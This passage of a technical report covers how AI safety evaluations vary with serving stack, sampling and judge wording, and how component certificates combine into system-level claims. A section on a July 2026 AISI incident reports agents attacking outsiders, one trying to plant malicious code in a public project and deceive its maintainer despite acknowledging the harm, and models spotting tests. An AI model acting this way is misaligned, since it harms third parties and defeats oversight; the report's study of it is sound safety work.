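To measure the difference between the two stacks, the evaluator sends the same prompts through both. Some prompts are harmful requests, and others are ordinary capability questions that serve as a control. If a new server changes the label on 2% of the harmful requests and 2% of the mathematics questions, it has probably made the model's output less stable in general. If only the refusals change, the evaluator should look for a safety-specific cause, such as a missing system prompt.

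Further runs, set up like swap tests, can measure how much each source contributes to the difference. In the table, the judge model labels each answer as a refusal or compliance.

| Source of variation | What to hold fixed | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The saved answers | The judge's instructions, or the judge model |
| Random sampling | The prompt and the whole stack | The random seed |
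| Serving stack | The token IDs, weights and sampling settings | The batch size, kernels or numerical precision |
| Input pipeline | The user's messages, weights and serving stack | The system prompt, template or tokenizer |

Repeated samples are necessary because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Suppose it complies with a certain prompt with probability p on the reference stack and q on the deployed one. If the evaluator takes one sample from each stack, the labels will differ with probability

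p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two samples from the same stack also differ sometimes, with probability 2p(1 − p) on the reference stack and 2q(1 − q) on the deployed one. Subtracting the average of these two from the expression above leaves only

(p − q)²

If the deployed stack doubles the compliance rate from 10% to 20%, samples from different stacks disagree 26% of the time. Samples from the same stack already disagree 25% of the time on average, so counting flips would barely reveal the doubling. When sampling is random, the evaluator should estimate each stack's compliance rate from many samples and compare the rates directly. Counting flips works better at temperature 0, where the server always picks the most probable token and repeated runs usually agree.

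Reviewers should then read the pairs of answers whose labels changed, because the judge may have changed its label when the model's behaviour stayed the same. Ideally, two people should review them without knowing which stack produced which answer. They should also read a random sample of the pairs whose labels did not change, since a judge can miss a real change by calling both answers refusals.

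Published results should list raw and confirmed flips separately, with the direction of each. If 20 prompts change from refusal to compliance and 20 others change from compliance to refusal, the average refusal rate stays the same, but users can get 20 harmful answers they could not get before.

Pairing also helps when the judge is unreliable. In a hypothetical example, a new template raises the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 4.5% as scored by one judge, and from 6% to 8.5% as scored by a stricter one. Switching judges changes the rate more than switching templates does, but the new template is worse under both judges. An evaluator who used the strict judge for the old template and the lenient judge for the new one would have reported an improvement, from 6% to 4.5%.

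### Batching and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses much of this design to study batching. Processing several requests together should not affect the answers, but computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

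Servers may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The resulting differences are tiny, and at temperature 0 they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. If one of those tokens begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, the whole reply can change.

Kadadekar first tested three small models, with one to three billion parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. An automatic scorer's labels changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the capability prompts. On these figures, batching seems to affect safety more than three times as often as capability.

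A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real and the other 46 were scoring errors, often because a model had reworded a refusal. The correction lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%, or one comparison in 600. It probably also weakens the contrast between safety and capability prompts. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, but most of the capability questions had fixed answers, so the scorer had more opportunities to make mistakes on the safety prompts. Kadadekar gives no corrected rate for capability prompts alone, and the correction depends on one reviewer.

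An effect this small is easy to exaggerate and also easy to miss. At a rate of 0.16%, an evaluator needs about 1,870 comparisons for a 95% chance of seeing at least one real flip. With 400 prompts, the evaluator has a 53% chance of seeing none.

In a larger study of 15 models, Kadadekar found that batching did not generally affect safety more than capability. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The safety flip rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and more of these flips went towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81).

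The models whose wording changed most with batching also had the most safety flips, with a correlation of 0.909. Kadadekar recommends using unstable wording as a warning sign, which seems sensible because it is easy to measure. But the scorer in this study matched text patterns, and nobody reviewed the flips by hand. Such a scorer has more chances to make mistakes when a model rewords its answers more often, which may account for part of the correlation.

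The best evidence that the arithmetic causes flips comes from a swap test. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose scores had changed in the earlier tests, using two sets of kernels on one type of server. vLLM's standard kernels produced 22 flips. Its batch-invariant kernels, which are designed to give the same result at any batch size, produced no flips and didn't change the text of any answer. The weights, prompts and hardware were the same, so the standard kernels must have contributed to the 22 flips.

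All 55 cases were included because their labels had changed before, so the 22 that flipped again do not show that batching changes 40% of refusals. Kadadekar presents the result as a test of the mechanism on small models and one version of vLLM, not as an estimate of how often flips occur.

Kadadekar separately tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the answers and found no overall effect, but this does not establish that sharing a batch is harmless. The test could detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 29 times the corrected rate of 0.16%, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 went towards unsafe answers.

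Kadadekar advises deployers to test refusals with the batch size and kernels they will use. But they should first check the effect of lower numerical precision, because it was much larger in related tests on the same stack.

### Seeds, temperature and the judge's instructions

Random sampling produces many more flips. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (A seed determines the random numbers that the server uses to choose tokens.) A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

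On average, 19.4% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 1.0, and 7.8% did so at temperature 0. At temperature 0 the server does not use random numbers to choose tokens, so the seed should make no difference, and those label changes must come from the serving stack or the judge. Larsen ran the models in batches without settings to enforce identical results. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama 3.1.

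The exact repeats also let an evaluator measure the judge's inconsistency. Among the 154 requests to which Qwen always gave the same answer, the judge changed its label on 9. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. For Llama, the judge changed its label on only 1 of 643 such requests, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge's noise on one model will be the same on another.

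Larsen suggests one sample per request at temperature 0 and more at higher temperatures, based on how well a few samples reproduce the majority label. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but the majority label can hide occasional harmful answers. If a model complies in 3 of 20 runs, its majority label is a refusal, but someone who makes the same request five times has about a 56% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Among the requests in the study that ever led to full compliance, the median expected number of attempts to get it was two. A safety report should therefore include the compliance rate for each request, or at least the number of requests with any compliance.

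The judge's instructions can affect results even more than sampling does. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected answers from six models to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, one per request from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same answers under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Even versions that differed only in surface wording produced rates up to 20.1 points apart.

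DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every version of the instructions, so large differences between models can persist when the wording changes. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates, and their order depended on the version. Zhang had no human labels for the answers, so could not tell which version was the most accurate.

Much of the disagreement concerned copyright. The rate of harmful answers varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests but by at most 5.4 points in any other category, and by 3.5 for cybercrime. Copyright requests were also the least stable category in Larsen's study. People disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, which may explain both results. An evaluator who is mainly concerned about weapons or hacking should report those categories separately, because an average across all categories could make those results look much less reliable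 than they are.

The table compares the size of these effects.

| What changed | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, after human review | 3 | Labels changed, per comparison | About 0.16% |
| Batch size, automatic scoring only | 15 | Safety labels changed, per comparison | 0% to 2.39% |
| Seed, at temperature 0 | 4 | Requests with any change in five runs | 4.9% to 12.0% |
| Seed, at temperature 1.0 | 4 | Requests with any change in five runs | 12.6% to 23.6% |
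| Judge's instructions | 6 | Range of the harmful-answer rate | 2.1 to 24.2 points |

The measures are too different to compare exactly. The share of requests with any change grows with the number of runs, while the last row gives changes in an average, where flips in opposite directions cancel out. But the contrast is large enough to matter in practice. If one team tests the reference stack and another tests the deployed stack with its own judge, a ten-point difference between their results may not be caused by either stack.

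### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A more serious case arose at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, according to its *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

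AISI's test settings contributed to what happened. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. It had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits.

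But the settings do not fully explain the behaviour. Some agents acted this way even when they had the correct instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. Only one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was affected, although that model also ran without its filters.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, replayed the worst run in a simulation without internet access. They resumed the task from an edited summary of the model's earlier work, which changed the model's input but not its weights. Some edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay they observed, even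 with 16 such edits.

When an explicit ban on the attack was added, the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

These replays separate missing information from a failure to act on it. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, adding that evidence should have stopped it. The evidence did not stop it, so the model's own conduct was part of the cause. The input mattered too, since the ban, a single clear instruction, prevented most of the attacks. A deployer could reasonably add such an instruction, but a failure rate of around one in eight is far too high for it to be the only safeguard.

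The replays also show a weakness in tests that only ask questions. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested this way often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. Each model had the same weights and the same facts when it answered the question as when it carried out the long task. Good answers to a safety questionnaire therefore don't support claims about how the same model will behave as an agent.

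To find out whether the problem was specific to this incident, the researchers tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. All the models ran in the same test harness, so the harness alone can't explain such large differences.

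The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising a test. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. Signs of a simulation are part of a model's input, and they can change its behaviour just as a faulty template can. An evaluator who compares a simulated reference stack with a live product should therefore report how often the model identified a possible test on each, because a difference in that rate could be mistaken for a difference between the stacks themselves.

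Anthropic found similar faults in its models when it reviewed separate incidents. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and would take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. This supports the view that AISI's settings revealed a problem with the model rather than creating it.

Järviniemi and colleagues kept the cyber filters off in all their experiments, and AISI notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, so these results do not measure how often users of a public product would encounter such behaviour. Running the same scenarios with the filters on would measure how much protection they add.

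AISI has since changed its test environment. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests and a review of how AISI designs its tests. In a later post, AISI (2026) argues that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The new controls make incidents less likely even if the models do not improve, so fewer incidents would be weak evidence of better conduct. To measure whether conduct has improved, AISI would have to run old and new models under the same settings.

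## Combining certificates of the parts into a claim about the whole

Suppose an evaluator finds a model safe on a reference stack, and the company deploying it separately checks its own input pipeline. Both results can be sound even though the product is unsafe. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method from software verification, specifies what the two certificates must establish before anyone can combine them.

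### The assume-guarantee rule

The rule uses a condition, A, on the inputs that the pipeline passes to the model. For a model that recommends drug doses, A might require the patient's weight to be in kilograms and within 1% of the true value. If the pipeline always delivers inputs that satisfy A, and the model behaves safely on every input that satisfies A, then the system is safe.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system containing component M has property P if it satisfies A. For a pipeline and a model, the rule becomes:

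⟨true, pipeline, A⟩ and ⟨A, model, P⟩ imply ⟨true, pipeline + model, P⟩

P is the safety property, and "true" means the claim needs no assumption. A real pipeline usually needs some assumption W about the world, such as that the scale works. W then replaces "true" on both sides, so the combined certificate depends on W as well.

The pipeline's guarantee must be at least as strong as the model's assumption. Suppose a hospital certifies only that every recorded weight is a positive number. Its certificate and the model's may both be accurate, but they can't be combined into a claim about the whole system, because a weight in pounds meets the hospital's condition but violates the model's assumption. When the two conditions match, either part can change without a new check of the other. For example, a hospital that buys a new records system only has to show that the new system's data still meets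 the model's assumption.

Agents complicate this because the model's output feeds back into its input. The pipeline may then satisfy A only if the model behaved well at the previous step, which may in turn depend on the pipeline having satisfied A at that step. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) explain in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that such circular arguments can be sound if they use induction, for example over time. An engineer would show that the first input satisfies A, and that whenever an input satisfies A, the model's answer and the tool's reply lead to a next input that also satisfies it.

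### The rule with percentages

Real pipelines and models meet such conditions only most of the time. Suppose the pipeline satisfies A on 99.5% of inputs, and the model is safe on 99% of those. Then

P(safe) ≥ P(A) × P(safe | A) = 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.985

Out of 100,000 requests, 99,500 reach the model in the required form, and the model handles 98,505 of them safely. The system is therefore safe on at least 98.5% of requests. The true figure may be higher, because the model may also behave safely on some of the 500 faulty inputs.

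These probabilities can be multiplied even if the two kinds of failure are not independent, because the 99% counts only inputs that satisfied A and so already reflects any link between them.

Sometimes both figures refer to all requests. Suppose the pipeline keeps its contract on 99.5% of them and the model keeps its contract on 99%, where the model cannot break its contract on an input that violates A. The worst case is that the two never fail on the same request, so the failure rates add up:

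P(both contracts hold) ≥ 0.995 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.985

This is the *union bound*, and it doesn't require independence either. It weakens quickly as parts are added. If ten parts each keep their contracts 99% of the time, the bound guarantees that all ten do so together at least 90% of the time. With a hundred such parts, the guarantee falls to zero. Similarly, if each step in a 20-step run has a 1.5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe step could be as high as 30%. A tighter bound requires working out how the failures are related, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) does for groups of language-model agents.

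### Laboratory figures and deployed inputs

The model's 99% has to come from inputs as the deployed pipeline delivers them. Imagine instead that an evaluator measured it on laboratory photographs, 5% of them taken at dusk. The model is safe on 99.5% of the daylight pictures and 89.5% of the dusk ones:

0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.895 = 0.99

In the deployed product, 30% of the pictures come from dusk:

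0.70 × 0.995 + 0.30 × 0.895 = 0.965

The bound for the system is now 0.995 × 0.965, or about 96%. The share of requests that may fail has risen from 1.5% to 4% because condition A allowed dusk pictures without limiting their proportion. The model is the same, the pipeline still satisfies A on 99.5% of inputs, and both original measurements were accurate.

The evaluator could avoid this by testing the model on saved inputs from the deployed pipeline. Reporting daylight and dusk results separately would also work, because each deployer could then weight the two figures by its own mix of inputs. A guarantee for every input that satisfies A is stronger, since it holds for any mix, but it usually requires a proof.

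### Proofs for drones and taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues (2018) illustrate the rule with a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One contract requires the brakes and vehicle to bring the speed to zero in time if the network outputs "red". Another requires the network to label red lights correctly. Proving this for all possible pictures is impractical, so they propose proving it for regions, each containing every input within a fixed distance of a known example. A verification program checks that the network gives all inputs in a region the same label.

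They had tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of its networks receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and recommends whether to turn. The method proved 177 regions safe. The network always gives the correct advice in 125 of them, and never gives a particular piece of wrong advice in the other 52. The method proves nothing about inputs outside these regions, so the researchers want a guard that recognises such inputs during operation and triggers a fail-safe action. The traffic-light car was only an illustration, and it is far easier to cover the possible inputs when they are five numbers than when they are photographs.

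In the 2023 study, Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading from a camera picture, and a controller steers accordingly. An industrial partner supplied two safety properties, which require the plane to stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it. In this system the camera and the network come first in the chain, so A describes the network's outputs.

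The researchers calculated A from models of the controller and the plane's movement, leaving out the camera and the network. Their algorithm finds the *weakest assumption*, which permits every sequence of estimates that is certain to keep the plane safe and forbids all others. It therefore requires only as much accuracy as is necessary for safety. In one version, position and heading each have three possible ranges, giving nine possible estimates. When the plane is far to one side and turned sharply in one direction, three of the nine estimates are safe, even though two of them are wrong. With 303 possible estimates, the calculation took only 82 seconds.

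They could not prove that TaxiNet satisfies this assumption, so they used it as a monitor that aborts the run when the estimates stop following a permitted sequence. A model checker, a program that searches all the states a modelled system can reach, confirmed that the system with the monitor never violates either property. But the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though it rises more slowly when the network is more accurate. The guarantee depends on these interruptions, and it applies to a simplified model of the plane.

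To estimate how often the monitor would intervene, the researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 pictures. In the version they published, the network recognises a centred plane as centred 96% of the time, but correctly identifies the position of a plane on one side of the taxiway only 32% of the time. The plane's position depends on how the network's earlier estimates steered it. In a loop like this, the mix of inputs depends on the system's own behaviour, so an accuracy figure from a fixed set of pictures can't serve as the model's percentage in the rule.

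Other researchers derive the condition partly from data, using *perception contracts*. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract as assigning a set of possible outputs to each true state of the system. Within a specified range of environments, the set must contain whatever the perception software actually outputs, and the controller must keep the system safe for every output in the set. Researchers have used such contracts to prove that a modelled car stays in its lane.

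*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied perception contracts to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The method found conditions under which each is safe and conditions that may make it unsafe, such as a low sun. These findings help engineers write W, the assumption about the world. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposed an *inverse* contract, which converts each perceived value into an estimate of its possible error so that the controller can allow for that error during operation.

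### Combining proofs with tests

Most systems have some parts that engineers can prove correct and others that they can only test. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines machine-checked proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions into one bound.

The main example is an automatic emergency brake that must keep a car at a minimum distance from the one ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate even if the camera is badly wrong, because the median always lies within any range that contains two of the three readings.

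This argument covers 35% of the simulated scenes, so the tool could spend all its testing time on the remaining 65%. In a second example, where a drone flies along a wall in wind, proofs cover 53% of the scenes. The table gives the lower bounds, after eight hours of simulation, on the probability that each system meets its safety requirement.

| System | Testing alone | Proofs and tests | Confidence |
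|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The proofs allowed the same amount of testing to support a stronger safety claim, but they did not make either system safer. For the drone, the highest failure rate compatible with the evidence fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

Vin and colleagues combine the contracts of different components with the union bound, which doesn't require failures to be independent. They do assume that the evidence is independent, so a misleading result for one contract doesn't make a misleading result for another more likely. They therefore multiply the confidence levels, and two results with 99.9% confidence each give 99.8% together. The assumption matters little here, because adding the two 0.1% error rates, which doesn't require independence, gives almost the same answer.

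The assumptions about hardware matter more. Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking slows the car as required at least 99% of the time, so no amount of simulation could have raised the bound for the brake above 99%. They also took the sensor guarantees as given. Neither example used a trained perception network. The simulated sensors added errors to the true values instead, and the paper leaves the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The examples show that the calculation is sound and saves testing, but not yet that it works for a real camera that relies on a neural network.

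Writing proofs has been a major obstacle to such methods, but that may be changing. The researchers spent significant time writing the proofs for the brake by hand, whereas Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. A separate program checked both sets, so nobody had to trust the AI's reasoning.

### Stating the condition for pictures and text

Writing A is easy for a patient's weight, but nobody knows how to write it for a clear photograph of a red light. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^(1,000 × 600 × 3) possible values, and no simple formula describes the ones that show a red light clearly. An ordinary request in English is no easier to define.

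Part of the condition, however, can be checked without describing the world. For a language model, a pipeline certificate can cover the conversion of messages into tokens. An engineer can require the deployed pipeline to produce exactly the token IDs that the reference stack produces from the same messages, and can check this with golden conversations. Describing which messages the model can handle safely is harder, because the model's certificate has to cover whatever people and tools write.

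TaxiNet suggests a way to avoid describing pictures. The researchers derived the condition from what the controller needed, so they never defined a good photograph. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents, applying contracts to the sequence of tool calls instead of the free text. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A program can check both the assumption and the guarantee during the run.

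Contracts on actions work for refunds because a refund has an amount and a limit. But if an agent that issues refunds lies to the customer about the refund policy, its tool calls may still be correct. Such contracts therefore seem well suited to payments, file access and vehicle control, but of little use for judging whether an answer is deceptive or helps with a crime.

Engineers can also check A while the system runs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, argues that checks before deployment are often insufficient for safety-critical perception and that monitors can supplement them. In the earlier example, suppose a monitor catches 90% of the inputs that violate A, raises no false alarms, and stops the system safely each time. The system is then safe on at least

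0.995 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.9 ≈ 0.9896

or about 99% of requests. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model's failures on valid inputs, which this monitor doesn't address. A monitor also has to be in the right place. When resizing turns two different pictures into identical numbers, as in Cakiroglu and colleagues' pairs, no monitor after that stage can tell them apart.

### When a correct repair makes the system worse

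A model learns from the inputs its pipeline gives it, including their faults. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls the result *entanglement*, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper warns that a model may have adapted to a badly calibrated signal, so that a silent correction suddenly changes its behaviour. For example, a model trained with a thermometer that reads two degrees too high may learn to raise an alarm at a recorded 40°C, when the patient's temperature is really 38°C. After somebody repairs the thermometer, the model won't raise the alarm until the patient's temperature really is 40°C, which is two degrees too late.

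Some teams make this worse by training a second model to correct the first one's output, then a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues point out that such a chain can reach a deadlock in which improving any single model harms the system. They suggest keeping a frozen version of each signal until someone has tested the new one, although the frozen version may become outdated.

Retraining would fix the thermometer example, but it doesn't always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that finds cars and pedestrians with two cameras. One model estimates *disparity*, the shift of each point between the left and right pictures, which is used to calculate the point's distance. Detectors then use the result. The researchers improved the disparity model and retrained the detectors. The table shows the average precision (higher is better) for one of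 the two types of detector they tested.

| Measure | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Average disparity error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Car detection | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Pedestrian detection | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrian detection, trained only on nearby people | 30.53 | 34.20 |

The new model was better at short range and worse at long range, and most cars were far away. The pedestrian detection test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate. But the detector's training data also included distant people, and Wu and colleagues think the noisier data for them made it harder to learn what a person looks like. When they trained the detector only on nearby people, the new model's better disparity estimates improved detection too.

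Contracts answer part of this objection. The average disparity error was the wrong condition for the car detector, which needed accuracy at long range. A contract with a separate error limit for distant objects could have ruled out the new model before anyone installed it. If a detector provably meets its requirement on every input that satisfies A, it will still meet that requirement with a new upstream model whose outputs satisfy A, although the detector may perform less well than before.

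Most model certificates rest on measured averages instead, and entanglement is a serious problem for them. A figure of 99% applies only to the pipeline version that produced the test inputs, including its faults. A corrected pipeline needs a new measurement, even if every engineer agrees that it is better. The pedestrian result is harder to deal with, because the input improved on exactly what the test measured and the retrained detector still got worse. Retraining creates a new model, so the old certificate no longer applies.

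### Faults that appear only in combination

Combining parts that each performed well separately often produces a smaller gain than their separate results suggest. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested 450 configurations of systems that search a document collection before a language model answers. Three changes that had each improved the search on their own were predicted to raise its score by 47% together, but they raised it by only 17%, partly because a step that reorders the search results already did some of the filtering that another change was meant to do. Across 17 combinations, the gain fell short of the prediction by 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%.

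In the same study, gains in faithfulness, meaning how well an answer keeps to the retrieved documents, were nearly additive. So whether separate measurements predict the whole depends on what they measure. In any case, the assume-guarantee rule establishes only that the system has property P if the premises hold, not that improvements add up.

A missing premise can explain some failures of this kind. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) chose the most accurate language model for each stage of a chip-design process. The end-to-end success rate did not improve, and one stage did worse than in any process that used a single model throughout. In several trials, a model failed to match the previous model's output to the template it had to fill in. Each model had done well at its own stage, but nobody had tested whether it could use another model's output. The invented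 pipeline that deleted a model's earlier reasoning failed for a similar reason.

Safety can fail in the same way. In an example from *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a user installs one add-on that can read files and another that can use the network. A security policy forbids any single add-on from doing both, because an add-on that did could send private files to outsiders. Each add-on passes, but the agent using them can do both. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, using a minimal case of three capabilities. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are safe alone on every input but unsafe when they can exchange messages.

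*Safety is Non-Compositional* concludes that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee for the system, however carefully engineers design them. That is true if validating a component means showing that it is safe alone, but it doesn't refute the assume-guarantee rule, which requires each part to guarantee what the next one needs. For the two add-ons, the file reader's contract would have to ensure that private text never reaches a tool with network access. If the reader can't ensure that, the proof fails before anyone installs the pair. Here it is also easy to apply the policy to the whole set of installed add-ons.

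Interactions that nobody anticipated are harder to handle. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) connects this problem in agent harnesses to decades of software research on features that work separately but conflict when combined. A contract can exclude a conflict only if its author knows which channels connect the parts. Two tools may affect each other through a shared folder, a rate limit or a summary of the conversation, and a proof that omits such a channel holds only for a simpler system than the real one.

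### What is still missing for foundation models

*Foundation models* are large models trained for general use, such as the language models in this report's agent examples. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out what engineers would need to certify vehicles, drones and robots that use these models. It describes full verification of a general-purpose model as technically remote and recommends certifying the system around the model.

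The first obstacle is the specification. Regulators and engineers use phrases such as "maintain a safe distance", which have no exact meaning until someone specifies the speed, the weather and the sensor uncertainty. A foundation model can draft a formal version, but the draft may omit an exception and still look correct, so a person or an independent program has to check it.

Translation between parts creates another gap. Many designs convert a camera picture into a list of objects and their positions, because software can reason formally about such a list. If the conversion leaves out a pedestrian, the vehicle can hit someone even if the later reasoning is flawless. Zheng and colleagues want each item to include its source, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid. That would help when the detection of a pedestrian is uncertain, but not when the pedestrian is missing from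 the list, because there would be no entry to attach this information to.

The researchers also want a better theory of how to combine evidence. A proof, a failure rate from simulation and a record of past operation support different claims, so they advise against merging them into a single confidence score. *ScenicProver*'s bounds are a partial answer, because the tool records which proofs, tests and assumptions support each result. Another difficulty is that foundation models and their surroundings change after approval. If a new version demonstrably meets the same contracts, checking the changed part might be enough, but most foundation models lack contracts precise enough to show this.

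Until these problems are solved, Zheng and colleagues rely on a design called Simplex. A capable but unverified controller operates the vehicle, and a simple, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. This suits a drone that can hover or a car that can brake. What the simple controller should do is less clear for an agent halfway through moving a company's database, because stopping may leave the data in a worse state than finishing would.

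### When separate certificates are enough

The case for combining certificates is strongest when a pipeline change leaves the model's input unchanged. If a new server's template and tokenizer provably produce the same token IDs as the reference stack for every list of messages, earlier results for the model on those inputs still hold, however the model behaves. The proof doesn't require a definition of "a clear picture" or "a harmless request". The serving stack still needs to be checked separately.

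Certificates of the parts also support a claim about the whole when software can check condition A on live inputs, the model's guarantee covers every input that satisfies A, and the contracts include every channel between the parts. Controllers with a few numerical inputs come closest to meeting these conditions. If the model's guarantee holds only on average, someone must have measured it on inputs from the deployed pipeline, which already requires much of the work of testing the pipeline and model together.

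Developers need to test the assembled system when they deliberately change the content of the input, because new system prompts, document collections and tools give the model inputs that its earlier tests may not have covered. They also need to test it when they retrain the model on a corrected pipeline, or when a long run or a combination of tools could cause harm.

The acceptable failure rate also matters. To show with 95% confidence that a system is safe on at least 98.5% of requests, an evaluator needs 199 representative test requests without a failure. For most chatbots, running those tests is much easier than writing contracts. Showing 99.999% at the same confidence would take about 300,000 requests, and even more if any failed. Proofs for some of the parts are most valuable for claims this strict, because they reduce the share of situations that only testing can cover.

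Testing the whole system can reveal a false premise even when the certificates appear to support the combined claim. About 15 unsafe results in 1,000 requests would be consistent with a bound of 98.5%. If the evaluator finds 40, as the dusk pictures would produce on average, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and at least one of the figures does not apply to the deployed system.

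## What certification rules ask of the input side, and when a change requires new tests

After an evaluator certifies a system, its operator will eventually want to change it. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices have long decided which changes require new tests, and they are now extending their rules to machine learning. The European Union and three US states have also passed laws specifically about AI. These rules and laws differ on whether anyone assesses the input side separately, who is responsible for it, and what triggers a reassessment.

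### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

Developers of conventional aviation software trace their code back to written requirements. Nobody can do this for trained weights, so EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks for *learning assurance*, planned work to show that a developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Data management is a separate step in EASA's guidance. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, the agency lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, alongside robustness testing and configuration control (tracking the exact version of every part). Developers also have to declare the conditions in which the system will operate.

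Much of this is not yet binding. In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on the AI Act's requirements. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to individual areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. They invited comments on a draft in August 2025. They aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to the slides for their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and EUROCAE scheduled the supporting material for June 2027.

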